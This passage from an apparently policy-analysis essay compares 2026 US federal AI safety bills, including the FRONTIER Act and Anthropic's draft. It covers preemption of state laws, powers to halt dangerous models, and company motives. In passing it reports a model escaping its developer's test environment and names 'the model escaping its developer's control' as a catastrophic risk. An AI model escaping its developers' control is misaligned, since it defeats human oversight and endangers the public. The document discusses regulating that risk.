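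Anthropic (2026) proposed tests for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. It wrote that Congress should not preempt state laws without a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's plan. It also offered several ways to block dangerous models, including letting an agency block them itself or requiring the agency to go to court.

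On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety part of their draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. They argued that a single standard would protect the public without "a patchwork of state regulations" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). One co-sponsor cited that week's news of a model escaping from its developer's test environment.

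OpenAI went further on 9 September and called for mandatory national regulation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Trump preferred a voluntary agreement, and on 29 September he signed one with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). He called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but no court can enforce it. A company could sign it whether it wanted a strict law or none, so signing is weak evidence of which it preferred.

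By October, Anthropic was circulating its own draft bill. Broadband Breakfast describes the main terms of the June draft, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes those of the FRONTIER Act, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes those of Anthropic's draft.

| | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (July) | Anthropic's draft (October) |
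|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for developers that spend at least $1 billion and most for those that spend at least $10 billion | The largest developers; Anthropic's June plan set the line at 10²⁵ operations, plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending |
| Tests | Publish the risks assessed and the results before release | Publish risk assessments by release; Commerce sets minimum requirements for safety plans | Test for serious risks and publish reports |
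| Auditors | Licensed, every six months | Yearly compliance audit; licensed bodies assess the largest developers continuously | Registered with Commerce, regular reviews |
| Power to stop a model | – | Commerce Secretary can order it, subject to later review in court | Commerce must ask a federal judge |
| Fines and liability | Up to $1 million per violation per day | The same, and up to $10 million for defying an order to stop | State liability law remains |
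| State laws blocked | Laws on developing models, for three years | New duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Some laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports |

The FRONTIER Act's spending thresholds cover three years and come with revenue thresholds of $50 million and $5 billion. A start-up that spent $2 billion a year on research but had no sales would therefore escape most of the Act's duties, though not those in Anthropic's June plan. The Act requires more of its auditors than the Illinois law does. They would judge whether a developer followed its own plan and also whether its precautions make a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In return, according to PolicyRisk, auditors would have broad immunity from lawsuits, except over deaths or serious injuries caused by their wilful misconduct.

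The clause on state laws is unclear about whether it covers existing laws. The sponsors' summary mentions only "new" state obligations but names the existing California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

Senators wrote their own bills. In 2025 the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced one that would require developers to give the government information about their systems before deploying them, according to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025). The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar drafted a bill on catastrophic risks in 2026.

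### Anthropic's draft and its critics

Politico revealed Anthropic's draft on 16 October 2026. Anthropic confirmed it to Reuters, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, and to AFP, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*.

Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it. Outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators if the payment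 did not depend on the result.

Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) goes too far in concluding that the government could not regulate a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. The threshold applies to blocking a model, and the duties to test, publish and report would still apply. Baker Botts notes that no reported incident has caused harm on the scale of the threshold, but the government would not have to wait for a disaster, because a judge would consider what a model might do. It is harder to say how likely the harm must be. A 1% chance of killing 100,000 people would kill more people on average than a 90% chance of killing 60, but a judge might consider only the second imminent.

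thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, collected objections from people who had read the text. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that Commerce would have to show in detail that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. The judge would also have to weigh the harm that a suspension would do to the developer. In Calvin's reading, the draft would stop states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model. The public would then depend on a federal power that was hard to use.

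Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, objected that the draft fell short of Anthropic's own condition for preempting state laws, which was that the federal law be at least as strong as the strongest measures in its June plan. He appears to be right about blocking, because one option in that plan would have let an agency act on an evaluator's finding of "significant risk", a lower bar than imminent risk. By that condition, Anthropic's draft should not have overridden state laws.

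Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI was milder, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft gave officials almost no power to write detailed rules and did not require the government to license evaluators, so evaluators might compete for business by being lenient. Anthropic had warned of such "evaluator shopping" in its June plan and suggested that agencies rate evaluators and assign some of them at random. Bullock also thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its terms for evaluators' access to information.

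*Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reports that Anthropic was on the defensive. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, replied that the draft bill was a basis for discussion and did not contain everything the company wanted. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (thezvi) reproduces much of his reply.

| Objection | Cimino's reply |
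|---|---|
| The draft blocks too many state laws | Anthropic will revise it to leave states a role in standards for evaluators and in developers' ability to shut down models |
| The standard for blocking a model is too high | Courts should guard against abuse, but the standard must not be so high that nobody can use the power |
| The harm thresholds are too high | They come from California law, and it is probably time to reconsider them |
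| The draft ignores the summer's incidents | It covers dangerous models used inside a company and requires reports when a model breaks out and reaches outside systems |

Cimino compared the court procedure to emergency orders against dangerous workplaces. thezvi answered that some AI accidents would be irreversible, so the government should stop a model first and argue about it afterwards. Under the FRONTIER Act, which is closer to thezvi's approach, the Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order, which would expire after 45 days, or a final one, which would expire after 90 days unless renewed on a new finding. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order.

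The better procedure depends on how often officials would be right. Suppose a hearing takes a week. If the alarm is real, the week's delay causes $1 billion of harm. If it is false, a week's suspension costs the developer and its customers $50 million. Suspending the model before the hearing is then better on average if the alarm has more than about a 5% chance of being real.

If officials misused their emergency powers, a smaller share of their orders would respond to real dangers. Anthropic had reason to fear misuse, because the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models in June. Bullock thought distrust of the executive could justify weaker emergency powers even for someone who took safety seriously. But the clauses weakening those powers would also protect Anthropic's revenue, so they aren't good evidence of its motive.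 Its response to a proposal that let officials issue provisional orders, with a hearing within a few days, would be better evidence, because a quick hearing would limit abuse without making officials wait for a judge before acting.

### Do the dates fit?

If companies support federal law mainly to escape stricter state rules, their support should rise with the threat of such rules.

| Date | State of the threat | Company's move | Consistent? |
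|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | No state law on frontier models | Altman asks Congress for licensing | No |
| August 2024 | California close to passing SB 1047 | OpenAI says the federal government should regulate | Yes |
| May–June 2025 | Moratorium would remove the threat | Anthropic opposes it | No |
| June 2026 | Two states have laws, Illinois considering one | OpenAI and Anthropic publish federal plans | Yes |
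| August 2026 | Three states have laws | OpenAI asks California for stricter rules | No |
| September 2026 | Three states have laws | OpenAI calls for mandatory national rules | Yes |
| October 2026 | Democrats expected to gain in the midterms | Anthropic circulates a draft with preemption | Yes |

The record is mixed for both OpenAI and Anthropic. Altman's 2023 request for a licensing agency came too early for state laws to explain it, though the agency could also have helped OpenAI by burdening newcomers. OpenAI's August 2026 request to California would have raised its own costs under state law, unless it had already paid for the safeguards. Anthropic preferred federal rules for years but endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, writing that AI "won’t wait for consensus in Washington".

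The companies' moves in 2026 could well have been a response to new evidence of danger rather than to the threat of state rules, because they learned of Mythos's abilities and the Hugging Face breach in the same months that states were acting. Anthropic's draft would let courts halt models used inside a laboratory, which a company worried by the breach would want. But a new danger is a reason to add federal rules, and the threat of state rules better explains why companies would want preemption, which removes state ones. Cimino gave another reason for preemption, that some members of Congress would not pass a safety law without it.

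Public opinion may also have moved the companies. Hendrix cites a survey in which 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. This is only partly a separate explanation, because voters who want regulation also make stricter state laws more likely, which raises *p* in the model.

Plans to sell shares could make a company value certainty. Anthropic filed for a public offering on 1 June 2026, according to a headline in The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026), and published its federal plan nine days later. At *p* = 0.2, the expected state cost is 14, so a firm that cared only about the average would oppose a federal law costing 15. A firm about to sell shares might support the law anyway if uncertainty about state rules reduced the firm's value by more than 1. But Amodei had asked for federal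 transparency rules a year before the filing, so the offering can explain the plan's timing better than it can explain the policy.

Investors' interests explain the demand for preemption better than the demand for federal duties. Andreessen Horowitz has stakes in many companies that would save money if one federal law replaced fifty state laws, and it helped fund an election network that campaigned for this. But those companies would save even more if the federal law required nothing. Investors who wanted low costs would therefore have had little reason to ask for independent evaluators or a power to block models, unless they expected the alternative to be stricter state rules.

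### Should federal law override state law?

The best argument for preemption is that a developer sells the same model everywhere. If California makes a developer change how it trains a model, people in Texas get the changed model too, although they had no vote on the law. Another argument, which OpenAI made against SB 1047, is that federal agencies know more about national security. Cimino pointed out that federal law already overrides state law on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices.

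Supporters also argue that one standard would cost less to follow. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* summarises their case as more innovation and less fragmentation. The savings would probably be modest for now because the three existing state laws are so similar, but they could grow if more states passed different laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists further bills in Michigan and Massachusetts but finds that they share the same core priorities.

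Opponents reply that Congress is slow. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the House's AI bills had reached the floor by mid-September 2026. By then, three states had passed frontier laws, which also gave Congress something to copy. If Congress blocks further state laws and its own rules turn out too weak, states can't correct the mistake. An expiry date limits this danger, but Broadband Breakfast reports that the June draft's transparency and audit duties would have expired along with the freeze on state laws.

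The argument for one authority is weaker for emergency powers than for paperwork. If a developer has 15 days to report an incident in one state and 72 hours in another, the difference adds work without an obvious benefit. A second authority that can stop a model is useful if the federal government fails to act. If federal officials missed half of all real emergencies, and officials in one state independently did the same, together they would miss only a quarter. But more authorities also mean more false alarms. If each of 50 states had an independent 1% chance of wrongly stopping a model in a given year, the chance that at least one did so would be 39%.

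Eight states asked a court to stop OpenAI from testing advanced models until it had adequate safeguards, according to a post that thezvi quotes. A single national court could apply one standard to all such requests, whoever made them. Congress could then let states ask for a suspension of testing without letting each state's courts order one.

### Companies that buy AI

A suspension also affects companies that depend on a model. In August 2026, JPMorgan Chase CEO Jamie Dimon was recruiting banks, utilities, airlines and others to a group that would work with the Trump administration on AI risks, according to CNA's *JPMorgan CEO Dimon leads new cross-industry effort to tackle AI risks*. On 19 November, JPMorgan, FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, Pfizer, John Deere and United Airlines launched America's AI Deployer Council. They said companies using AI had "so far been left out of the conversation"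 (Mills, 2026, *Corporate America demands a stronger voice on AI*).

John Bailey, an adviser to the council, complained that developers have to report incidents to regulators but not to the businesses that use their models. He also objected that if officials used a "kill switch" after an incident, the sudden loss of a model could create new dangers for companies that had built it into critical systems. Anthropic's customers experienced some of this during the nearly three-week suspension in June.

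The council and the developers have conflicting interests on incident reports, because developers may prefer to keep bad news from their customers, so lawmakers can learn something from hearing both. Orders to stop a model would cost both groups money, so their agreement is weaker evidence that such orders would do more harm than good. The council can still supply facts that developers lack, such as how long an airline would need to switch to another model. Lawmakers could use these facts to require backup plans, or a gradual shutdown where the danger allowed one.

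### After the midterms

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. Democrats also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments. Grande (2026) reports that the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI separately renewed their calls for tighter rules on 30 November.

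The elections changed the bargaining over preemption before the new Congress met. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined bill in December, while Republicans still controlled the House. thezvi had warned against accepting preemption in those final weeks because safety advocates could expect better terms in January.

Suppose the elections raised *p* in the model from 0.5 to 0.8. The expected state cost would rise from 20 to 26, so the firm would accept a stricter federal law than before in exchange for preemption. But lawmakers who want strict rules would have less reason to offer that deal, because the states would be more likely to adopt them anyway.

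Trump could still veto a strict federal law, and he had dismissed calls to slow AI development as "negative forces". Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so Democrats would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Their gains therefore made stricter state laws more likely in the near term than a strict federal one. In November, members of both parties formed a House caucus on AI safety and innovation, which might help find those votes.

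Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan began to rework the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Obernolte. Her new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also require more incident reports, as well as disclosure and audits when a developer uses AI to build new models with little human involvement.

The new version is close to the federal minimum in the worked example. Companies that mainly want relief from state rules would probably oppose it and hold out for full preemption. If OpenAI or Anthropic supported it, the threat of state rules could not explain their support.
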